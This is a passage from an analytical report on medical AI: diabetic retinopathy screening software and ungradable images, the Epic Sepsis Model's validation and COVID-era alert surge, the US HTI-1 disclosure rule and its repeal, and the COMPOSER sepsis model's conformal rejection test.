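The last row is closest to what should happen in a clinic. Specialists see the five ill patients, and 26 healthy people make an unnecessary trip. The differences are small because so few people got no result. They are also slightly uncertain, because the 2018 paper reports ten ill patients among 33, and the FDA's first summary gives the number of people without a result as 33 in one place and 38 in another.

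People drop out of the analysis for reasons connected with their health, such as a cataract, which clouds the lens and spoils the photograph. Among the 73 participants whom the researchers could not analyze, 48% had a lens that was clouded or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the rest. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The paper reports no significant difference by race, though a simple comparison of those two shares would show one. More than half of the 73 were left out because they had no Wisconsin grade, so the software's quality check accounts for only part of these differences.

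The maker can also change which photographs count as usable. Version 2.3 introduced a new quality algorithm, which the company tested on the stored trial photographs. It accepted the first photographs of slightly more patients than the old one did (64.9% against 62.7%), but slightly fewer patients had accepted photographs in the end (95.2% against 96.4%). Sensitivity among patients who got a result hardly changed. The test may be a bit unfair to the new algorithm, because the operators had stopped taking photographs once the old one accepted them.

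### Google's system in Thai clinics

At about the same time, Google was trying a similar system in Thailand, which had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and typically emailed the normal-looking pictures to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. The answers took another week or two, whereas software could give one while the patient was still in the room.

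For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the study. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow connections also delayed uploads to the remote servers that ran the software. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

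Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

On the first attempt, IDx-DR gave no result for 317 of 850 people in its trial, or 37%. Eye drops and as many as six attempts reduced this to 4%, so the 4% figure does not show that Google's check was much stricter. The American operators had much more time to try again than busy Thai nurses did. Interviews and observation cannot show how many of the rejected patients had retinopathy, so the study is better evidence about the burden of a strict check than about whether the check was worth it.

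*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later test of Google's system on 7,651 patients at primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting retinopathy that threatened sight. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review, gives its sensitivity as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%. Staff referred 31.5% of the patients for suspected disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. As a precaution, regional specialists also read every photograph, so the screening still involved doctors.

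### Unusable photographs in ordinary clinics

More recent data suggest that 4% is optimistic for everyday use. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* covers results that Temple University researchers presented at a conference in 2024. At nine primary care sites, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% at two eye clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. All the operators had been trained, but Madelyn Class, who led the study, suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. These figures are percentages of photographs from one health system, so they aren't directly comparable with the trial's percentage of patients. They do suggest that the effect of a single training session fades and that clinics need to track each photographer's results.

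*Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* compares IDx-DR with three ophthalmologists. The software gave no result for 89 of 495 patients (18%). At least one ophthalmologist was willing to grade 81 of those 89. However, the software never rejected a patient whom all three were willing to grade, so its standard does not look too strict.

Doctors disagree about which images they can read. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. According to the paper, programmes usually refer patients with ungradable images because about half have significant eye disease.

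A lenient image-quality check also has drawbacks. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes another program, at a community health centre in Moga, India, where the software accepted images of 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered the images of 50 eyes unreadable, 21 of which had cataracts, and the software rejected only four of those 50. This leniency spared patients many retakes and referrals, but the software also gave results for 46 eyes that the graders could not see well enough to check.

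### Whether the patient reaches a specialist

A strict check is safer only if someone then examines the patients whose photographs it rejects. Suppose two clinics each screen 1,000 people, 200 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. The software flags 90% of the ill patients whose photographs it accepts. Everyone it flags sees a specialist, and specialists never miss the disease. The clinics differ only in how many patients have unusable photographs.

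| | 5% unusable | 40% unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with usable photographs | 190 | 120 |
| Ill patients flagged | 171 | 108 |
| Sensitivity, leaving out unusable photographs | 90% | 90% |
| Ill patients with unusable photographs | 10 | 80 |
| Healthy patients with unusable photographs | 40 | 320 |
| Ill patients found if everyone without a result sees a specialist | 181 | 188 |
| Ill patients found if half of them do | 176 | 148 |

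Both clinics could report 90% sensitivity. If everyone referred attends, the clinic with more unusable photographs finds more disease because specialists see more of its patients, although 320 healthy people have to make the trip. If only half of the patients without a result attend, that clinic misses 52 ill people and the other misses 24.

Half is a realistic figure for follow-up attendance. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended referral appointments when AI-supported screening gave them immediate results, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human to grade the images. In the Temple study, 58% of primary care patients had follow-up appointments, compared with 80% at the eye clinics. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned young people with diabetes to AI screening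 at their diabetes visit or to an ordinary referral. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, everyone in the AI group completed the eye examination, compared with 22% in the other group. Of those with abnormal results, 64% saw an eye-care provider, again compared with 22%. Despite this large improvement, about a third still did not go. The participants were also younger than most of the adults for whom the FDA authorized IDx-DR.

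These attendance figures may not hold for people whose photographs could not be graded. A patient who hears that software has found signs of disease has a clearer reason to travel than one who hears that the picture was blurred. Little research addresses this. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis, found that AI screening increased attendance, but the studies it covered lacked data on ungradable images, so it could not determine how many of these patients dropped out. Accuracy studies often lack such data too. For example, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a recent study from Liberia, evaluated its software among participants with gradable images.

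Clinics can keep more of these patients. In the IDx-DR trial, nearly a quarter of those who got a result got it only after eye drops during the same visit. An eye doctor can also review a rejected photograph remotely before anyone asks the patient to travel, which would have suited the Thai clinics, where doctors were already reading photographs by email. Remote review would not settle every case. For every patient IDx-DR rejected in the comparison above, at least one of the three ophthalmologists had also declined to grade the images. Another meta-analysis, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, attributes the improvement in attendance to changes to the whole care process, and recommends immediate results and counselling, and help with booking the appointment. A clinic that buys the software also has to pay for this work,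 and it needs a specialist who can take the extra patients.

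## A hospital sepsis alert and the US disclosure rule for such software

IDx-DR reached clinics after a trial and an FDA review, and the results of both are public. Many hospital prediction tools, of which the Epic Sepsis Model is the best known, reach clinics more directly, as a feature of the software that stores patients' records. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used record software from the model's maker, Epic Systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals had the sepsis model. The FDA had not cleared the model as a medical device, so it had no device labelling and no public FDA summary.

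The model estimates a hospital patient's chance of developing sepsis, which is most treatable when antibiotics start early. Every 15 minutes, the software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record into a score. If the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. Nobody has to take a photograph or enter extra data, so no operator checks whether the patient is suitable for the model, whereas a medical assistant does this in an IDx-DR clinic.

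### What hospitals knew when they installed it

Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Customers could read documentation about the model's training data and accuracy, and Epic has said that hospital administrators could also see the formula and its inputs. Hospitals therefore had some information for judging the model, but nearly all of it came from Epic, which sold it.

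Outsiders had much less information about the model because it was proprietary. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, on the grounds that nobody had evaluated it adequately despite its wide use.

Epic used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis. A hospital assigns these codes so that it can charge for a patient's stay, usually after the patient has gone home. They record that the patient had sepsis but not the hour at which it began. An alert that arrived six hours after a doctor had recognized sepsis and started antibiotics would therefore count as correct, even though it helped nobody.

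### Michigan's test

Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), so COVID-19 did not affect the results. The researchers used clinical criteria to determine when sepsis began and found it in 7% of stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

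They also counted the patients whose scores reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. It flagged 18% of all stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would catch about 18% of the cases, so the model was better than chance, but an alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

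Many of the patients the model did flag were already getting treatment. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of everyone with sepsis. These are the patients an alert is most likely to help.

The number of patients clinicians must evaluate for each one with sepsis depends on the counting method. If they respond once per stay, it is about eight. An article in Hospital Pharmacy Europe gives 109, which applies if they reassess a patient every time the score passes the threshold, looking for sepsis that will begin within the next four hours. The article also describes 76–83% and 63% as the shares of sepsis cases that the model identified according to Epic and Michigan, respectively. Those figures are AUROCs, and treating them as sensitivity makes the model look almost twice as sensitive as it was.

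Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning each hospital must do before using the model, including the choice of threshold. With a lower threshold, the model would have caught more than a third of the cases. But the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold, so choosing a different one would not have raised it.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also disagreed about definitions. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had measured different things, and he considered billing codes alone "imprecise" and of little clinical meaning. A hospital buying an early warning system needs to know whether the warnings come early, and Michigan's figure is closer to measuring that.

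The patients, the years and the definition of sepsis all differed between Epic's figures and Michigan's, so the drop from 0.76–0.83 shouldn't be attributed entirely to the change of hospital. Nobody can tell from the two AUROCs how much each difference contributed. Michigan is also only one health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions that some providers had reported success with the tool, which is possible even with a weak model if staff respond well to its alerts.

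Epic has since revised the model. *STAT* reported in October 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Michigan's results describe the original version, so they don't show how accurate the new one is. A hospital that retrains the model on its own records has a version that no other hospital has tested, so it needs to measure the accuracy itself.

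### The surge of alerts in spring 2020

The University of Michigan had stopped using the alerts before it published any of this. The hospital paused the model in April 2020 when nurses reported that it was alerting too often, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They collected scores from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives combined daily figures for all 24 hospitals.

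| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 43% more alerts than three weeks before it, even though they had 35% fewer patients.

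The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so fewer of the healthier patients were there. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so the drop in patient numbers explains at most about half of the increase, and additional alerts explain the rest.

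It is harder to establish whether those alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, suspected that COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. This is plausible, but the study of 24 hospitals can't confirm it because it did not measure the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. Many alerts may therefore have correctly identified patients in danger but prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

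The distinction may not have mattered much to the nurses. Karandeep Singh, who worked on both Michigan studies, points out in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. He argues that hospitals need a body that can give guidance as soon as such a situation arises. Michigan had one, which is probably why it could act within a month.

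The software did not detect the change, and the model kept scoring every patient. COMPOSER, a newer sepsis model, can withhold a prediction for a patient unlike those in its training data. People noticed the change because their workload increased, which is an unreliable way to find a failing model. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to stop issuing alerts while patients with sepsis deteriorated, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions and no added workload to reveal the problem.

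A simple chart of the share of patients with an alert might have given earlier notice. That share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case, then reached about 11% in the second week of the pandemic and 15% in the third, before Michigan's nurses had persuaded the hospital to act. The total number of alerts would have been a worse measure, because it hardly changed in the first two weeks while the wards were emptying. But these figures are averages over 24 hospitals. The share would fluctuate more at a single small hospital, and the smaller hospitals in the study showed no consistent pattern.

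### The 31 source attributes

The federal government had little direct control over a tool like Epic's while the FDA did not treat it as a device, but it had some control over the record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies such software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so developers have a strong reason to get their software certified. HHS (2023) estimated that certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

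ONC used this power in a rule known as HTI-1, published in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). The rule introduced duties for "predictive decision support interventions". The definition, given in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from "training or example data". A sepsis score easily fits this definition, as does an estimate of whether a patient will need to return to hospital, but a fixed rule that a committee wrote from a treatment guideline does not.

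From January 2025, certified software that included such a tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. They fall into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who paid for it, what its output is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
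| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, settings and patients to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Who was included, whether inputs such as race or sex were used, how well the data fit the intended setting |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where, on which patients and how |
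| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data; studies of outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer or hospital checks validity and fairness over time, and the results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often someone updates the tool and corrects its performance |

This is close to a full list of operating conditions. It was also binding, unlike the FDA's draft advice on device labelling.

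The developer of the certified record software had to supply the information only for tools it supplied itself. Epic would therefore have had to complete the list for its own sepsis model. If a hospital built a model or added one from another company, the record software had to provide fields for the 31 attributes, but its developer did not have to fill them in. ONC had proposed that the software should indicate to users when another party's attributes were missing, but it dropped the idea, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A doctor could therefore open the page for a third-party model and find it blank without explanation.

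*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, tells hospitals that they must provide the 31 attributes for models they build themselves. This probably goes further than the rule, because the certification duties apply to developers of certified software, not to their customers.

Even for its own tools, a developer could mark some attributes as unavailable, including external validation and results on local data. HTI-1 did not require anyone to do a validation study.

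Designated users at a hospital could read the attributes in plain language, but researchers, patients and rival hospitals could see them only if somebody published them. Developers had a separate duty to manage risk. For each predictive tool it supplied, a developer had to analyze the risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce them, and set rules for how it acquired and used data. It also had to review the documentation every year. A summary of this risk management was available to the public.

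### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after these duties began, HHS proposed to abolish them. HHS (2025) described its proposal, HTI-5, as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the department received more than 6,400 comments.

ONC published the final version on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned to drop, but went ahead with its planned deletions for predictive tools. According to National Law Review, these include the source attributes, users' ability to access and modify them, the risk-management duty and the annual review. The deletions take effect on 28 December 2026. Certified software must still support decision tools, but its developer no longer has to describe them.

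ONC's general argument is that certification had come to take up developers' time without improving their products. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's promise in the rule that developers will have "more time to support providers' specific technological needs" and hospitals more products to choose from. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, puts the projected savings in compliance costs at $1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the source attributes cost.

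Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal's case against the attributes was that they had not been shown to be clinically useful and that the White House wanted to deregulate AI. In the final rule, ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users had not engaged with the attributes.

Hospitals objected, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision tools as they were. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians complained that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

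ONC answered a broader version of this complaint, that deregulation moves costs from developers to their customers. It said that customers are probably already paying for the functions that certification required, and that they will at least see the price if developers now charge for them separately. In its analysis, ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on new technology rather than lower their prices. This reply is reasonable about money but does little to address vetting, because a hospital would not learn from a separate price which patients Epic trained the sepsis model on.

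ONC removed several other criteria on the grounds that the functions were so widely used that developers would keep them anyway. It can't easily offer the same reassurance about the source attributes, because it argued that hardly anyone used them. If that is true, developers have little commercial reason to keep supplying them.

### Did anyone use the attributes?

The evidence that clinicians ignored the attributes comes from developers, who had to pay to produce them. It is still plausible, because clinicians would ignore the attributes for the same reasons they would ignore long device labels.

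However, bedside staff were not the only intended readers. HHS did originally say that the rule would inform clinical users, but AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health-records professionals, also describes the attributes as a way for organizations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A committee of five people can do that for a hospital with 3,000 clinicians. If only those five read the attributes, the hospital could still use them to judge the tool, even though most clinical users had not engaged with them.

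There are a few signs of this kind of use. *Appendix C* includes the attributes in a checklist for hospitals considering a new AI tool, and claims that the rule led several academic medical centres to adopt model cards for their own software, though this is one guide's account and not a survey. The hospital association's wish to keep the requirement is also some evidence, since its members were the customers. None of this shows that the attributes improved decisions. But the proposal to remove them came within twelve months of their introduction, so the lack of demonstrated benefit is weak evidence that there was none.

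The Epic Sepsis Model can serve as a test of the list's value. If HTI-1 had applied in 2018, a hospital committee that read the completed attributes before switching the model on would have learned that the training data came from three health systems and were at least three years old. It would also have seen Epic's performance figures. The entry for external validation might well have been "not available".

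That last entry would have been the most valuable. The committee would have learned from it that the only accuracy figures came from the developer, and that the hospital should run the model silently on its own patients before turning on its alerts. A hospital that did so could have made the same discovery as Michigan.

The attributes would not have revealed the AUROC of 0.63, because nobody had measured it. They might not have revealed the problem with billing codes either, because none of the 31 directly covers how the developer decided which patients had the disease, although the FDA's draft for devices does. No developer in 2018 would have listed a pandemic of a new virus among the situations in which the software should not be used. The entries on monitoring might have prompted a hospital to track its alerts, which would have helped in March 2020 if someone had looked at the results.

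On this evidence, ONC had a fair case for simplifying the requirement, but not for abolishing it. Developers could have stopped maintaining pages for bedside staff and sent a shorter document to the people who approve the software. Epic already gave its customers information about training data and accuracy, so the cost of a standard version for one tool would probably have been modest. The burden would have been greater for a small company with many tools, especially with annual reviews.

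### What hospitals can ask for instead

Hospitals can still demand the information by contract. The obligations of predictive tool developers now come mainly from customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws, and National Law Review advises developers to check what these already require.

A contract can require more than HTI-1 did, including a local test before launch and a warning whenever the developer changes the model. But each hospital has to negotiate its own, and a large academic centre with its own data scientists has much more bargaining power than a rural hospital with 25 beds. Changing record software is also so expensive and disruptive that a hospital can hardly threaten to leave over a missing validation study. Contracts are usually private too, so an answer one hospital gets from a developer doesn't help other hospitals.

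The other laws are narrower. FDA requirements apply only to tools that the agency regulates as devices. Nondiscrimination law gives hospitals a reason to find out whether a tool uses race or sex as an input, which was among the 31 attributes, but does not provide that information. State laws on medical AI often address different problems. California's AB 3030, for example, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care without a clinician's review, so it would not cover a risk score on a nurse's screen.

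Voluntary model cards can replace some of what the repeal removes. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and others, publishes a template that closely follows the HTI-1 attributes, so hospitals don't need to write their own questions. But developers fill in the template themselves and may decline to, and companies with good results have the most reason to take part.

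A hospital can deal with that weakness by writing the template into its contract, which would keep the standard questions and give the hospital a legal right to the answers. For a sepsis model, the contract should also require an exact account of how the developer decided who had sepsis and when it began, and should allow the hospital to publish the results of its own tests. HTI-1 left out both terms. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to any new disclosure requirement.

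## A sepsis model that declines to predict for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER (Conformal Multidimensional Prediction of Sepsis Risk), a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, compares each patient's data with stored examples from its training data before it gives a score. If the patient is too unlike all of the examples, the output is "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this check as a way to establish the model's "conditions for use". Epic's model, by contrast, kept scoring every patient when COVID-19 arrived.

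### From a patient's record to a score

COMPOSER makes a prediction every hour from 40 items in the patient's record. Thirty-four are vital signs and laboratory results that change during the stay, and the rest are facts such as age and time in hospital. The record always has gaps. A nurse may have measured the patient's heart rate ten minutes ago, while the last lactate test may have been yesterday.

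The first of the model's three modules handles these gaps. It carries each old measurement forward but gives it less weight as it ages:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours since measurement / 24)))

The model learns a separate α for each variable, so a quickly changing measurement can lose weight faster than a stable one. With α at its starting value of 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a six-hour-old result 0.88 and a day-old result 0.54. Every variable is on a scale where 0 is the average, so a shrinking weight moves an old result toward the average.

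This design also limits how much the model can learn from the frequency of testing. Doctors test patients more often when they are worried about them, but testing habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relied on testing frequency would probably do worse at a new hospital. A small neural network, the encoder, then compresses the weighted data into 40 numbers, called the patient's representation.

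The second module tests whether this representation is familiar. If it is, the third module, another small network, turns it into a risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the alert threshold at 0.561 in intensive care and 0.414 in the emergency department, so that the model would catch 80% of septic hours in the training data.

### The familiarity test with numbers

The second module uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that evaluate a new case by ranking it against stored ones. COMPOSER stores two equally sized sets of representations, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients.

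Each representation can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. To measure how unusual a patient is, the software adds up the patient's similarities to everyone else in the set and reverses the sign. It scores each stored example the same way so that it can rank them all.

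Suppose the septic set has 99 examples, and two of them are at least as unusual as the new patient. The standard formula counts the new patient as well:

p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03

The patient is among the 3% most unusual cases, so they fail the test against this set at the 5% level. COMPOSER then repeats the test with the non-septic set. It accepts the patient if p is above 0.05 for either set and otherwise returns "indeterminate".

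| | Septic examples at least as unusual | p | Non-septic examples at least as unusual | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 of 99 | 0.03 | 39 of 99 | 0.40 | Accepted |
| Patient B | 59 of 99 | 0.60 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | Accepted |
| Patient C | 2 of 99 | 0.03 | 3 of 99 | 0.04 | Indeterminate |

Patient B passes one of the tests by resembling the septic examples, but this is not a diagnosis. The third module still has to calculate the risk.

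The formula in the COMPOSER paper doesn't add 1 to the numerator or denominator, so the first p would be 2/99, or about 0.02. With 99 examples, this difference never changes the decision. It could matter with a very small set, but the researchers had data from more than 90,000 hospital visits, so their sets were probably large.

### What the 5% level guarantees

The mathematical guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not change how probable the data are. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 stored ones, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance of being among the five most unusual is then 5%, whatever the data look like. Using two sets does not raise the chance of rejection for a patient who belongs with one of them, because a patient is rejected only after failing both tests.

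The test limits how often the software declines to predict for familiar patients. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar patients the software will catch, let alone how many wrong predictions. If a new virus changes how fever relates to sepsis but leaves the rest of the record looking ordinary, every patient could pass the test. Hospitals would also need a separate age check, as with IDx-DR, because the researchers studied only adults.

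The limit is also an average. If the software rejects 50 of 1,000 familiar patients, all 50 could be on kidney dialysis. A hospital would need to check the rejection rate separately for groups such as dialysis patients.

In COMPOSER, even the 5% limit doesn't strictly apply, because the stored examples aren't a random sample of past patients. Shashikumar and colleagues chose them by how much data was missing and how large the model's error was, using the cut-offs that scored best on a measure that penalizes missed sepsis more than false alarms. They also took the examples from the encoder's training data, whereas the usual method sets aside examples not used in training.

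COMPOSER rejected at least 13.6% of the non-septic hours in every group of patients the researchers tested, including a random fifth of the San Diego emergency patients. That group should have been as familiar to the model as any patients could be, so many rejected patients probably had incomplete records or were of a kind that is hard for the model to classify, rather than coming from an unfamiliar population. Rejecting them may well be sensible, but a hospital cannot tell from the 5% setting how many rejections to expect.

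### The 2021 evaluation

The data covered 515,720 patients from the San Diego health system and Emory University Hospital, in six cohorts, three from intensive care and three from emergency departments. Each hour of a patient's stay counted as one prediction window, for a total of over six million.

| | Non-septic windows rejected | Septic windows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
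| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER rejected septic windows about half as often as non-septic ones, partly because of how the researchers chose the stored examples. In the median cohort, 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic windows rejected, so the model could not have warned of their sepsis during the hours that mattered. In each cohort, it raised at least one timely alert for more than 90% of septic patients.

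The model's AUROC was 0.925 to 0.953 in intensive care and 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments. The researchers used a modified AUROC, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.63 that Epic's model reached in Michigan. They counted an alert as correct if it came 4 to 48 hours before sepsis, and silenced the model for six hours after each alert. In this study, Epic's model reached 0.889 in San Diego's intensive care units and 0.876 in its emergency departments, so differences in scoring or patients account for most of the gap between the new model's results and Epic's in Michigan.

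The researchers compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network at Emory and with Epic's alert in San Diego.

| Setting | Model | False alarms per 1,000 patient-hours | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, intensive care | Plain network | 296 | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| | COMPOSER | 43 | 90.7% | 24.3% |
| Emory, emergency | Plain network | 172 | 82.1% | 13.0% |
| | COMPOSER | 38 | 94.7% | 13.4% |
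| San Diego, intensive care | Epic | 132 | 84.3% | 31.2% |
| | COMPOSER | 29 | 93.6% | 35.5% |
| San Diego, emergency | Epic | 50 | 94.2% | 35.9% |
| | COMPOSER | 47 | 92.4% | 20.8% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit at Emory, the plain network would have raised about six false alarms an hour, while COMPOSER would have raised fewer than one. About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who were seriously ill in some other way or had a suspected infection without organ failure.

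COMPOSER's advantage over Epic was much less clear in the emergency department. It raised almost as many false alarms, and its PPV was lower. But the models were operating at different sensitivities. COMPOSER caught 80% of the septic windows, while the paper's other figures imply that Epic's alert caught only about half. COMPOSER also gave more notice, alerting a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic. The comparison favored COMPOSER, though, because its developers had trained it on earlier patients from the same hospitals, using the same definition of sepsis.

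The Emory results are a better test of how well the model works at another site. Shashikumar and colleagues write that they trained it only on San Diego patients. However, their list of settings includes a "domain classifier" and a "target dataset", which developers normally use to adapt a model to a second site, and they do not explain either one in the main text. If the target data came from Emory, the test was less independent than it appears.

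### How much the rejection test contributed

Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the 77–85% reduction in false alarms to labelling unusual inputs as indeterminate. Their comparison can't establish this, because COMPOSER also had the weighting for old measurements and the encoder, which the plain network lacked. Running COMPOSER with the rejection test switched off would help isolate the test's effect, but the main text reports no such result.

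The published numbers don't show how much of the reduction in false alarms came from the test. In intensive care, the test rejected about a quarter of non-septic windows. If these would have triggered false alarms at the average rate, rejecting them would have removed about a quarter of the false alarms, and the other modules would account for most of the improvement. But the plain network raised a false alarm in 33% of non-septic windows at Emory. If almost all the rejected windows were among those, the test alone could explain most of the improvement.

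Some of the gain may also come from leaving rejected windows out of the results. The windows in the results table add up to about 4.9 million of the full six million, and the missing share is close to the share that COMPOSER rejected, so the table probably covers only accepted windows. If the model rejected 13% of septic windows, a sensitivity of 80% on the accepted ones would mean that it detected about 70% of all septic windows.

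The intensive care figures for Emory in the table above are also hard to reconcile. If both models had caught the same number of septic windows, an 85% cut in false alarms would have raised the PPV from 23% to about 67%, but it rose only to 24.3%. Rejecting 13% of septic windows is far too little to explain the gap, so the two measures probably count alerts differently. The specificities imply a smaller reduction in false alarms, about 72%. COMPOSER does seem to have produced far fewer false alarms than the plain network, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure or on the claim that the rejection test was responsible.

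### Deaths from sepsis in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. If a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last answer for more than half of the alerts. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse.

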